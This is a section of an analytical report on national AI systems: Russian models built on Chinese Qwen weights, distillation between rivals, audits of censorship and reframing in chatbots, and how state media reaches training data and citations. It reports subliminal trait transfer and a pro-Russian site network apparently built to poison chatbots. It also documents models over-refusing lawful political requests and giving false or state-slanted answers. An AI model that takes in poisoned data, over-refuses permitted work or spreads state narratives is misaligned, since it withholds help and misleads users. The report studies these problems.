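The clearest evidence that national systems overlap comes from Russia, where most leading models started from Chinese ones. The table combines findings from Kuteynikov and Popovets and from bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), which drew on tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

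| Russian model | Company | Chinese contribution |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex | Weights of Qwen2.5-32B |
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | Weights of Qwen3-235B |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Weights of Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | MTS, a mobile operator | Weights of Qwen2.5-32B, with newer Qwen models in later versions |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online retailer | Weights of a Qwen model |
| GigaChat | Sber | Design modelled on DeepSeek; Sber trained its own weights |

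Yandex began training its new model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, rather than from the random weights developers normally use, and says this took about a tenth of the time that starting from random weights would have. The model therefore started with whatever Qwen had learned about language and the world, and Yandex's further training changed some of it. For GigaChat, Sber copied much of the arrangement of DeepSeek's layers and calculations. That design contains no facts, so whatever GigaChat has learned about Bucha or Taiwan came from the text Sber used to train it.

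For YandexGPT 5 Pro, Yandex used a "base" version of Qwen, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. That version should lack most of Alibaba's trained refusals but would keep any slant in the pretraining text. For Alice, Yandex mentions only "Qwen3-235B weights", without saying whether they came from a base version. In Russia Matters' test, Alice called the conflict in Ukraine a war. That word may have come from Qwen, from Yandex's training or from a web page Alice had looked up.

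Russian law accepts this arrangement. The "national" category seems designed for companies that build on Qwen, while GigaChat is the most likely candidate for "sovereign" status. The draft rules described by Sostav also require that the developer of a national model be able to retrain it freely and change how it works, which open weights allow. Alibaba can't withdraw weights that Yandex has already downloaded, but it could stop releasing the weights of new models. Yandex would then have to train from scratch or fall behind.

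Putin has warned that a model trained on "alien values" will quietly pass them on to its users, according to TV Rain. But the values test may not catch Chinese influence, because it looks for conflict with Russian law and values. For example, Moscow officially agrees with Beijing that Taiwan is part of China, so examiners would have no reason to object if a Russian model had inherited that position from Qwen.

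### What people use across borders

China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, more than 42% of the population and up from about 250 million a year earlier, according to official figures reported in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026). The figures don't show how many of these people also use a foreign model. Some clearly do, since the study of trust in institutions discussed earlier recruited people in China who used both DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

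Russians use a good deal of Chinese AI. In its January 2026 report *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 43% in Russia, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and based its estimates on indirect data, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. But American companies don't serve the countries at the top of its list, as one would expect if people turn to the best free chatbot they can easily open. The Moscow Times reported in August 2026 that Russian businesses were also turning to Chinese models.

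VPNs make any estimate by country less reliable. Someone in Moscow who reaches ChatGPT through a server in Amsterdam appears to be in the Netherlands. National figures therefore tend to understate the use of American models in Russia and China, and to overstate the share of use that goes to services Russians can open directly, such as DeepSeek. Surveys of VPN use don't solve the problem, because people also use VPNs for Instagram, YouTube and work. The Beijing students who got free access to the open internet mostly ignored foreign news until they were paid to look at it.

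Open-weight models spread across borders more easily than apps. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models narrowly overtook American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with about 17% of the total against just under 16% in the year to August 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of audience size, though. An automatic testing program may download the same model a thousand times without anyone reading its answers, while Yandex can serve millions of people from a single download.

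In many third countries, people can use both American and Chinese systems. They may also use a Chinese model without knowing it, because a local company can put its own name on an app that runs Qwen. China's content rules apply to services for the public in China, but CEIAS notes that some of the resulting censorship is in DeepSeek's weights, so a developer in Nairobi who downloads them has to retrain the model to remove it. Unlike Soviet jamming, which was limited by the transmitter's range, this by-product of domestic censorship can spread wherever the model is useful.

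### Distillation as an unplanned link

Distillation connects rival systems even when neither side offers the other a service. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The aim is usually to make the weaker model better at programming, mathematics or reasoning, but if the collected answers include an account of the war in Ukraine, the model learns from that too.

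On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict distillation meant to build a competitor.

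Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). In the same report, an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't address the complaint that Chinese companies used other firms' models in breach of those firms' terms.

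Less is known about whether political content crosses over with the skills. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass on traits that nobody would notice in the training data. In one experiment, a model that had been given a liking for owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too, although they contained no reference to owls. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same weights and largely disappeared otherwise.

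An American model and a Chinese one normally start from different weights, so hidden transfer of this kind is unlikely between them, and political content would have to pass through the answers themselves. A company would pick up little of it by collecting only solved programming problems, but could pick up a good deal from millions of ordinary conversations. Chinese developers also train their models further and must pass the registration test before launch, which should remove much of what the government objects to. Chinese models still refuse many political questions that American ones answer, but it's impossible to tell from these refusals how much political content arrived through distillation and how much the companies later removed.

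Material that nobody thinks of as political is more likely to survive censorship. An American model's explanation of how a vaccine works, or of why a bank failed, contains judgments about which facts matter, and a Chinese censor has no reason to delete them. If distillation is as common as the American agencies believe, Chinese users may already be getting many of the same everyday explanations as Americans. Distillation would make the systems more alike on most subjects, but they would still differ greatly on the few that the Chinese government controls.

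### How closed the systems are today

China comes closest to having a closed national AI information system. Its rules cover every chatbot offered to the public, American companies stay out, and hundreds of millions of people have domestic services to use. But the system is closed mainly to foreign services. Chinese developers publish model weights that people abroad can use, and some of these developers learn from American models.

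Russia doesn't yet have a closed AI system, although it has a law that could help create one. Foreign models remain legal, DeepSeek is popular, and most of the leading domestic models began as Chinese ones. On present evidence, the Russian system is partly an extension of the Chinese one, with Russian training and filters added. After March 2027, the government could narrow the choice of models by requiring approved ones in schools or public services as well as in government databases. The United States is the most open of the three countries to foreign models, although its companies' restrictions help close the other two countries' systems.

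More countries may try to build their own AI systems. Chatham House expects defence spending and the desire for independence to fragment the AI industry further, though it acknowledges that this forecast is speculative. Russia's experience suggests that a country can put its own name and rules on an existing model much sooner than it can build one from scratch.

Nobody has studied the users of foreign AI as carefully as Radio Liberty's researchers studied its listeners. Figures for registered services, downloads and market share don't show why people consult a foreign model or whether they believe its answers. For a comparable study, researchers would ask people in Russia or China whether they had used a foreign model in the past week, whether they had asked it about public affairs, and what they did when its answer contradicted a domestic model's. The AI companies could answer part of this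 from their logs, which record what people ask but not whether they believe the replies.

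## Audits of how models from rival states answer the same questions

Researchers audit chatbots by putting a fixed set of questions to several models and comparing the answers. These audits show what chatbots actually tell people, which can't be learned from Chinese laws that forbid certain answers or from Russia's plan to test its models' values.

### How an audit works

Researchers first need questions on subjects that a government is likely to censor. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compiled 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015.

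Asking the questions in more than one language helps separate the effect of the language from that of the model. Researchers also repeat each question, because a model's output is partly random and it may refuse on one try and answer on the next. Pan and Xu put each question to most of their models in 100 separate conversations.

Researchers then have to classify the answers. Pan and Xu identified refusals with a program that looked for short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I am unable", and it agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time. Omissions are harder to identify, because researchers must first decide what a full answer would contain. For example, a full answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

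An audit also needs a control set of less sensitive questions. A model that refuses 40% of sensitive questions is avoiding particular subjects if it refuses only 2% of harmless ones, but is generally restrictive if it refuses 35%. Pan and Xu used 30 such controls and checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on them.

A count of refusals misses answers that are fluent but false. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The reply contains no apology, so the program records it as an answer, and a reader who has never heard of Liu has no reason to look further. The reply misinforms that reader whether or not the mistake was deliberate, and it may not have been, since models also invent facts about people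 who rarely appear in their training data.

### Refusals by Chinese models

When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3%. BaiChuan refused more often than DeepSeek, but about 8% of its answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 22% of DeepSeek's. The American models ranged from 6% to 10%.

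Pan and Xu's results suggest that developers' choices matter more than training text in explaining why Chinese models refuse more questions than American ones. Censors have already removed a great deal from the Chinese text that Chinese models learn from. If that were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse far less in English, and American models should refuse far more in Chinese. Every model did refuse somewhat more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two countries' models also shrank on less sensitive questions, which makes a general lack of skill or data an unlikely cause.

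The models' English answers don't settle whether refusals come from censored training text or from China's rules, because a model uses the same weights in every language, and what it learned from censored Chinese text could affect its English answers too. In Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the rules took effect in August 2023. This could mean that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university, and a single model is weak evidence about a law's effect.

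The exact rates are a poor guide to current products because most of these models are old. BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot, two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and the DeepSeek and GPT-4o models from early 2025. Pan and Xu tested the models through programming interfaces, and the consumer apps could be stricter. In Ernie Bot's app, some questions led to a suggestion to change the subject, and then the whole conversation disappeared.

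Censorship can also affect people who aren't asking about politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

### What the answers leave out

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked for omissions as well as refusals. They analysed how 14 models described 2,371 political figures when asked in up to six languages. They called refusals, error messages and stock replies hard censorship, and defined soft censorship as leaving out a fact that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as an accusation of war crimes.

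Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but these seemed aimed mainly at each company's home audience. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out, so it would have looked fairly open in an audit that counted only refusals.

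The figures for soft censorship are less reliable. Noels and colleagues warn that their mostly Western panel may exaggerate omissions by other models. Their 80% rule can also make the audit miss omissions. If all 14 models answer, at least 12 must mention a fact before its absence counts as an omission (80% of 14 is 11.2). If the three Chinese models all leave out a fact, at most 11 models can mention it, so the audit records no omission.

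Auditors can also look for omissions by comparing a model's answer with its reasoning, which DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. It returned an error or a blank for only 12. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the topic, but the answer contained none of the topic's key words. These cases were concentrated in politics, the legal system and history.

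Key words are a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a protest without using the word, or use the word and say nothing useful. The control set was also small. None of the 20 control topics produced such an answer, but this would happen about one time in ten even if their underlying rate were the same 11%. A finer comparison, of how many key words from the reasoning also appeared in the answer, found a difference between sensitive and control topics that chance is unlikely to explain.

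DeepSeek refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions, while Qiu and colleagues recorded outright blocks on less than 2% of theirs. Qiu's team used different definitions and covered a much broader set of topics, including the economy and public health. Refusal rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

### From refusing to reframing

Refusals may also be giving way to answers that present the government's version of events. A model might, for instance, describe the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, or call a detention centre in Xinjiang a vocational school. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open-weight models that can interpret images, using photographs of politically sensitive subjects and, for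 some subjects, questions in text alone.

The study included four successive generations of Qwen:

| Qwen model | Refused | Advanced the official narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A simple search for refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals in the study but less than 5% of the reframed answers. Someone who relied on that search would have concluded that Qwen was becoming more open.

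Yang and colleagues relied on AI models to judge the answers, and human experts agreed only weakly with one another about which answers were reframed. The trend in Qwen may also have causes other than tighter censorship. The later models' answers were about four times as long, which left more room for official phrases. These models may also have recognised more of the photographs, and a model that doesn't recognise a photograph of the events in Beijing in 1989 can't give the official version of them.

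The Chinese models reframed 13% of their answers overall, compared with 4% for the two Western models, one French and one American. When a second AI judged the answers, the gap was much smaller but in the same direction. Language had a more consistent effect, with every model reframing more often in Chinese than in English.

### The same request in China and elsewhere

The studies so far compare models that differ in many ways at once. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model the same requests and changing only the place. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional country. The Chinese model Kimi provided a detailed plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

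| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the gap of 62 percentage points, because the requests were otherwise identical. The American models showed the same pattern more weakly, so sensitivity about China is not unique to companies under Chinese law.

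The Chinese models also refused more often when asked to help organise people than when asked to express a view. They refused 24% of requests to express support for a government and 54% of requests to organise people in support of it. For criticism of a government, the figures were 42% and 66%. For similar non-political activities, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors were more concerned about posts that could bring people together than about criticism. But the models still refused many requests that involved only criticism, even though three of the four could correctly identify these as not involving organisation about 95% of the time. The companies seem to have restricted more than that research would predict.

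These requests were for help rather than facts, but epistemic security also includes people's ability to act on what they believe. A citizen who knows a river is polluted but can't get help with a petition is worse off than one who can.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models often deflected instead of refusing. They pointed users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English. The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank to about 20 points. Counting deflections as refusals widened it again, but not to the English level. An audit that used only English or counted only explicit refusals would therefore misjudge what people in China experience.

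The study includes more recent models than Pan and Xu's, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max. It also shows that national averages can be unreliable. In a separate test, the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. A model's refusal rate was also a poor guide to how hard its restrictions were to get around.

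### Russian models

Samokhodskyi's test remains the most direct evidence of how a Russian model describes the war in Ukraine, but it produced only 21 answers from each chatbot, seven in each language. Two people scored them independently, Res Publica reports. In Russian, Yandex's Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account on six of the seven questions and refused none, according to Samokhodskyi. Its Russian answers stated that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and agreed that Kyiv had a Nazi government, Samokhodskyi wrote in the Kyiv Independent. In English it refused six of the seven. In Ukrainian it mostly refused or gave the Kremlin's version, Nilsson-Julien reports.

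DeepSeek used the Kremlin's terms in two of its seven Russian answers, for example by calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup". With only seven questions, one answer changes a score by 14 percentage points, and one answer per question can't show how often a chatbot would repeat that answer. Samokhodskyi says in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the method is not meant to prove intent.

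Other evidence on Russian models is inconsistent. Noels and colleagues found that YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, the language in which Alice refused nothing. When asked about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT once replied only that many websites had information on the topic. Alice avoided questions about Bucha in 2024, and The Moscow Times reported that Alice and Marusia, a chatbot from the social network VKontakte, also avoided the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk. But in the Russia Matters test of July 2026, Alice eventually said that Russia had started the war.

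Alice may have moved from refusing to endorsing, as Qwen did with images, and then changed again. But these tests used different products and questions, so they can't establish a trend. That would require asking Alice the same questions every few months.

GigaChat's answers about the war have had less scrutiny. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by its developers, describes a "censorship filter" meant to reduce inappropriate content, which may explain the stock refusals that Noels and colleagues found. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) points out that nearly all audits of political bias have tested the big commercial models or general-purpose open-weight ones, and few have tested models tuned for a particular region.

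### American models

American models also refuse political requests unevenly. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026) tested eight American models and two versions of DeepSeek in March 2026. The Board reviews content decisions by Meta, whose Llama was among the models tested.

Researchers asked models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places where such criticism is legal or goes unpunished (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) and 34% of requests about places that punish it (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey).

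| Model | Refused, places that allow criticism | Refused, places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

On this test, DeepSeek behaved much like several American models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it did not make such material about any political leader, but it produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. It also refused 48% of requests about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 8% for the other four places that allow criticism.

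The researchers asked in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. They couldn't tell whether the refusals came from the training text, from safety training that discourages answers that could put protesters at risk, or from a deliberate rule. They tested the underlying models with the cloud companies' extra filters turned off, so a consumer chatbot might behave differently.

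A model that won't write a flyer may still answer factual questions accurately. In Samokhodskyi's test, each of the four American chatbots answered 18 to 20 of the 21 questions about the war accurately. Each treated a documented fact as a matter of opinion in one to four answers, which Samokhodskyi calls false balance. Grok, for example, said that who "provoked" the conflict depended on one's perspective. The criticism is fair if the question is who invaded, but deciding who "provoked" the conflict also requires a judgement about causes and blame.

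### Disagreement about facts and about values

Rival models can give different answers to questions of fact, such as whether soldiers killed civilians in Bucha, and to questions that are largely about values, such as whether Xi Jinping governs well. Two societies can live with disagreement about values more easily than with disagreement about facts.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, measured differences over values by asking two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 issues, 30 concerning each country. Another model rated the texts, 36,000 from each model, on a scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical. In most conditions, about half or more of the texts were neutral. The American models tended to be more favourable to the United States and the Chinese models to China, but the language of the request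 affected the ratings slightly more than the model's country of origin did. On Chinese issues, the share of wholly favourable texts rose from 11% in English to 30% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and from 6% to 22% for the American GPT-4o-mini.

Pan and Xu found the reverse for refusals, where a model's origin mattered much more than the language. The two results are compatible if developers deliberately train models to refuse, while the models' opinions come more from the training text in each language. Chupilkin's finding that language affected American models' ratings of the war in Ukraine fits this explanation.

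A model's country of origin still has some influence on the values it expresses. Buyl and colleagues, who collected the descriptions of political figures that Noels and colleagues later used, concluded that models reflect their creators' ideology. That applies to American companies as much as to Chinese ones, and no model can serve as a neutral standard for measuring the others.

No audit has measured both kinds of disagreement on the same questions, so the share of the total divergence that concerns facts is unknown. The separate audits allow a rough comparison. On Pan and Xu's questions, which were mostly about people and events, DeepSeek refused about 36 percentage points more often than the GPT models and gave completely inaccurate answers 12 to 16 points more often. Most of the measured gap on facts about Chinese politics therefore came from refusals. By contrast, Alice's seven Russian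 answers about the war included no refusals and six false accounts.

The gap in values was smaller than the gap in refusal rates. Based on Lim and Röttger's averages, at least 8% of the Chinese models' texts in English on Chinese issues would need a different rating to match the American models' mix of ratings, as would at least 15% of their texts in Chinese. But these figures aren't directly comparable with the refusal rates, because Pan and Xu deliberately chose censored subjects, while Lim and Röttger took theirs from the news.

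Disagreements of opinion and of fact also overlap. Yang and colleagues found that 57% of answers with both an official narrative and a factual failing invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% of answers with a factual failing but no official narrative. A reader may take an answer that praises a "vocational training centre" as a difference of opinion about Chinese policy, when the disagreement is over whether the people inside are prisoners.

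## How state media and foreign material enter a model's answers

The audits found that a model's opinions shift with the language of the question, probably because the training text in each language has its own slant. Governments write some of that text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced government-written text from web pages to chatbot answers in six studies, five of them about China. They mainly tested chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't have to follow Chinese content rules.

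### Government text in the training data

The researchers began with text that the Chinese state had certainly shaped. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's ideas. They call this state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models.

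The study compared texts by counting the five-word sequences they had in common. If two texts each have 100 different sequences and share 20, the score is 20 ÷ √(100 × 100) = 0.2. A page counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against an article. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the term.

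Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. The wording had spread across the rest of the Chinese web, so a developer who removed every official site would still have kept most of it. Li and colleagues counted only pages on state outlets' own sites and found that they made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages in another training collection. The 12% figure implies about the same share (0.12 × 1.64% = 0.2%), but the two teams used different collections and definitions, so the match may be partly coincidence.

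Waight's team writes in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such a collection as Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio counts pages on any site that reuse government wording, but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. A fairer comparison also counts pages elsewhere that reuse Wikipedia's wording, and when the team did this, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

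State outlets seldom charge readers, which makes their text easy to collect. Li and colleagues gathered 118 million articles by state and public media from collections that developers use to train models. Among the English articles, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent rise occurred because independent public broadcasters began to block web crawlers, while the controlled outlets mostly did not. State and public outlets together supplied only 0.19% of English web text in 2025. Their share is larger in languages with little text online, at 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian.

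The dataset also includes the main Cold War stations. It classes Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty as government-controlled, following a 2025 change in the ratings it uses. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. The United States has more English pages in the dataset than any other country, with 15.7 million compared with Russia's 8.3 million. In other languages, Russia has 6.2 million pages and the United States about 208,000, though gaps in the underlying collections may explain part of that difference. A Chinese or Russian company that trains a model on English web text may therefore be including Voice of America pages in its training data.

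### Does the text change the answers?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private, so finding government text in a public collection doesn't prove that their models were trained on it. Waight and colleagues tested five commercial models using 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it supplied the rest almost exactly. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were very probably in the training data, but the result doesn't show which sources they came from or whether they affected the views expressed in the models' answers.

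The researchers ran a training experiment on Llama 2, a small open-weight model that had learned little Chinese. They trained one copy further on scripted news, one on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same period, and one on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then got the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had read none of the extra text. If the extra text had made no difference, each copy would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. The copy trained on scripted news did so almost 80% of the time after only 6,400 articles. The other two collections had a similar but weaker effect.

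When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The copy trained further on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy, while the copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered yes.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text, so it is the only direct evidence that government text causes a more favourable slant. But it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial model. The researchers added the scripted articles near the end of training, when new text has the most influence, whereas a commercial developer mixes such articles with a vast amount of other material. The 80% figure also measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

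The slant spread to languages the extra articles weren't in. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, in line with how many tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. Text that officials wrote for readers in Beijing could therefore affect what a model tells someone in Taipei or Tokyo.

### From one small model to commercial chatbots

If commercial models had learned from the same material, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine human raters couldn't tell which language each had come from. On average, the raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance.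 With an AI model as the judge, the share for questions about China was higher for larger models, at 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

The pattern also appeared when the researchers used 822 questions that real people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese. About half of the political requests sampled from the same source were for ChatGPT to write something for school or work. The slant can therefore end up in essays and reports that appear under the users' names.

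Since the model and the question stayed the same, the change of language must have caused the change in the answers. But this doesn't show why the Chinese answers were more favourable. Chinese writers may praise their government because they approve of it or are afraid to criticise it, and a model would learn from that text as well. The Llama experiment makes government scripts a credible part of the explanation. Measuring how large a part would require training a commercial model with and without the scripts, which nobody outside the companies can do.

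The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable models' answers about its government were in the local language relative to English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time for the countries with the least press freedom, compared with 54% for those with the most.

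This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, such as how much text their people put online. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which rules out the explanation that some languages are more polite about every government.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they could identify only some of the state-influenced text, and that none of their experiments shows how a commercial model would answer if it had not been trained on any. They measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were accurate. A model can praise a government without stating anything false, so the six studies are better evidence about slant than about false beliefs.

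### The same tests on 2026 models

Most of the models in the paper were obsolete by the time it appeared in 2026, so the team repeated three of the six studies on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. The correlation between press freedom and pro-government slant was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The pattern had persisted through two years of development. The correlation measures how consistently slant increases as press freedom falls, but not how strong the slant is.

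The rerun's results exclude any question that a model refused in either language, according to *Cross-National Audit*, which sets out the method. This removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases from memory. Larger models usually memorise more, but a change in method may explain part of the increase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team told the new models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers, but reused the old models' original replies. The team did not repeat the Llama experiment, so the causal evidence still comes from small, older models.

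Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of pairs, but *Model Audit* notes that the model was already strongly pro-China in English, where it called the country's legal system "fundamentally fair and just".

The team therefore also compared the models with one another, using the Bradley-Terry method. This gives each model a strength in each language, and the chance that model A's answer is more favourable than model B's is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength was about 40 times the average model's, so its answer would be more favourable than the average model's about 98% of the time (40 ÷ 41). Other companies could hide their models' language gaps in a similar way. If a chatbot translated every question into English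 before answering, the gap would vanish, but any slant in the English training text would remain.

### Which pages chatbots look up

Many chatbots also retrieve documents when they answer, so government text can reach an answer even if the model never saw it in training. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, examined which news outlets seven AI systems cite. When people asked in their own country's language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic.

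The systems cited state media almost exactly in line with its traffic, at 1.01 times its share, but cited the matched commercial outlets at only 0.61 times theirs. The ratio of about 1.65 (1.01 ÷ 0.61) therefore comes from commercial outlets being cited less than their traffic would predict. Paywalls and blocks on AI companies' programs may be the reason, though Carragher did not test this.

The language of the question also made a large difference. When questions were in a country's national language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets were to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when questions were in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the gap. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. In a larger set of answers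 to English questions, Carragher found no significant preference for state-controlled outlets.

The 1.65 figure is based on 2,961 citations in 16 countries, from three of the seven systems. A separate country-by-country test found no reliable preference, and Carragher warns that statistical claims from the smaller dataset are hard to defend. The result for Russian is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for a worldwide pattern is weak.

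Retrieved state media can also make answers less accurate. In the experiment by Li and colleagues on disputed territories, state media articles moved models' English answers further from Wikipedia's position in eight of 16 tests and closer in two. English-language state media, which governments aim at foreigners, made a model's answers vary more across languages than domestic media did. Giving the models media from all the rival claimants together made their answers more consistent across languages but no more accurate.

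The wording and subject of a question also affect which sources a chatbot cites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that chatbots cited Russian state sources twice as often when asked about peace talks as when asked about Ukrainian refugees. Of the four chatbots it tested, ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and was the most affected by biased questions. In September 2026 Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were still serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

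### The dispute over the Pravda network

Chinese state media influences foreign models as a by-product of addressing Chinese readers. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, may be a deliberate attempt to influence them. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers filter the network out of their training text, reports that it includes over 190 sites. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

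The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, but few people seem to read them. The German broadcaster DW reports that some of the network's pages had only around 1,000 visitors a month, while the Russian state channel RT's site had 14.4 million visits. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project concluded that the network probably existed to influence chatbots. People now call this tactic "LLM grooming".

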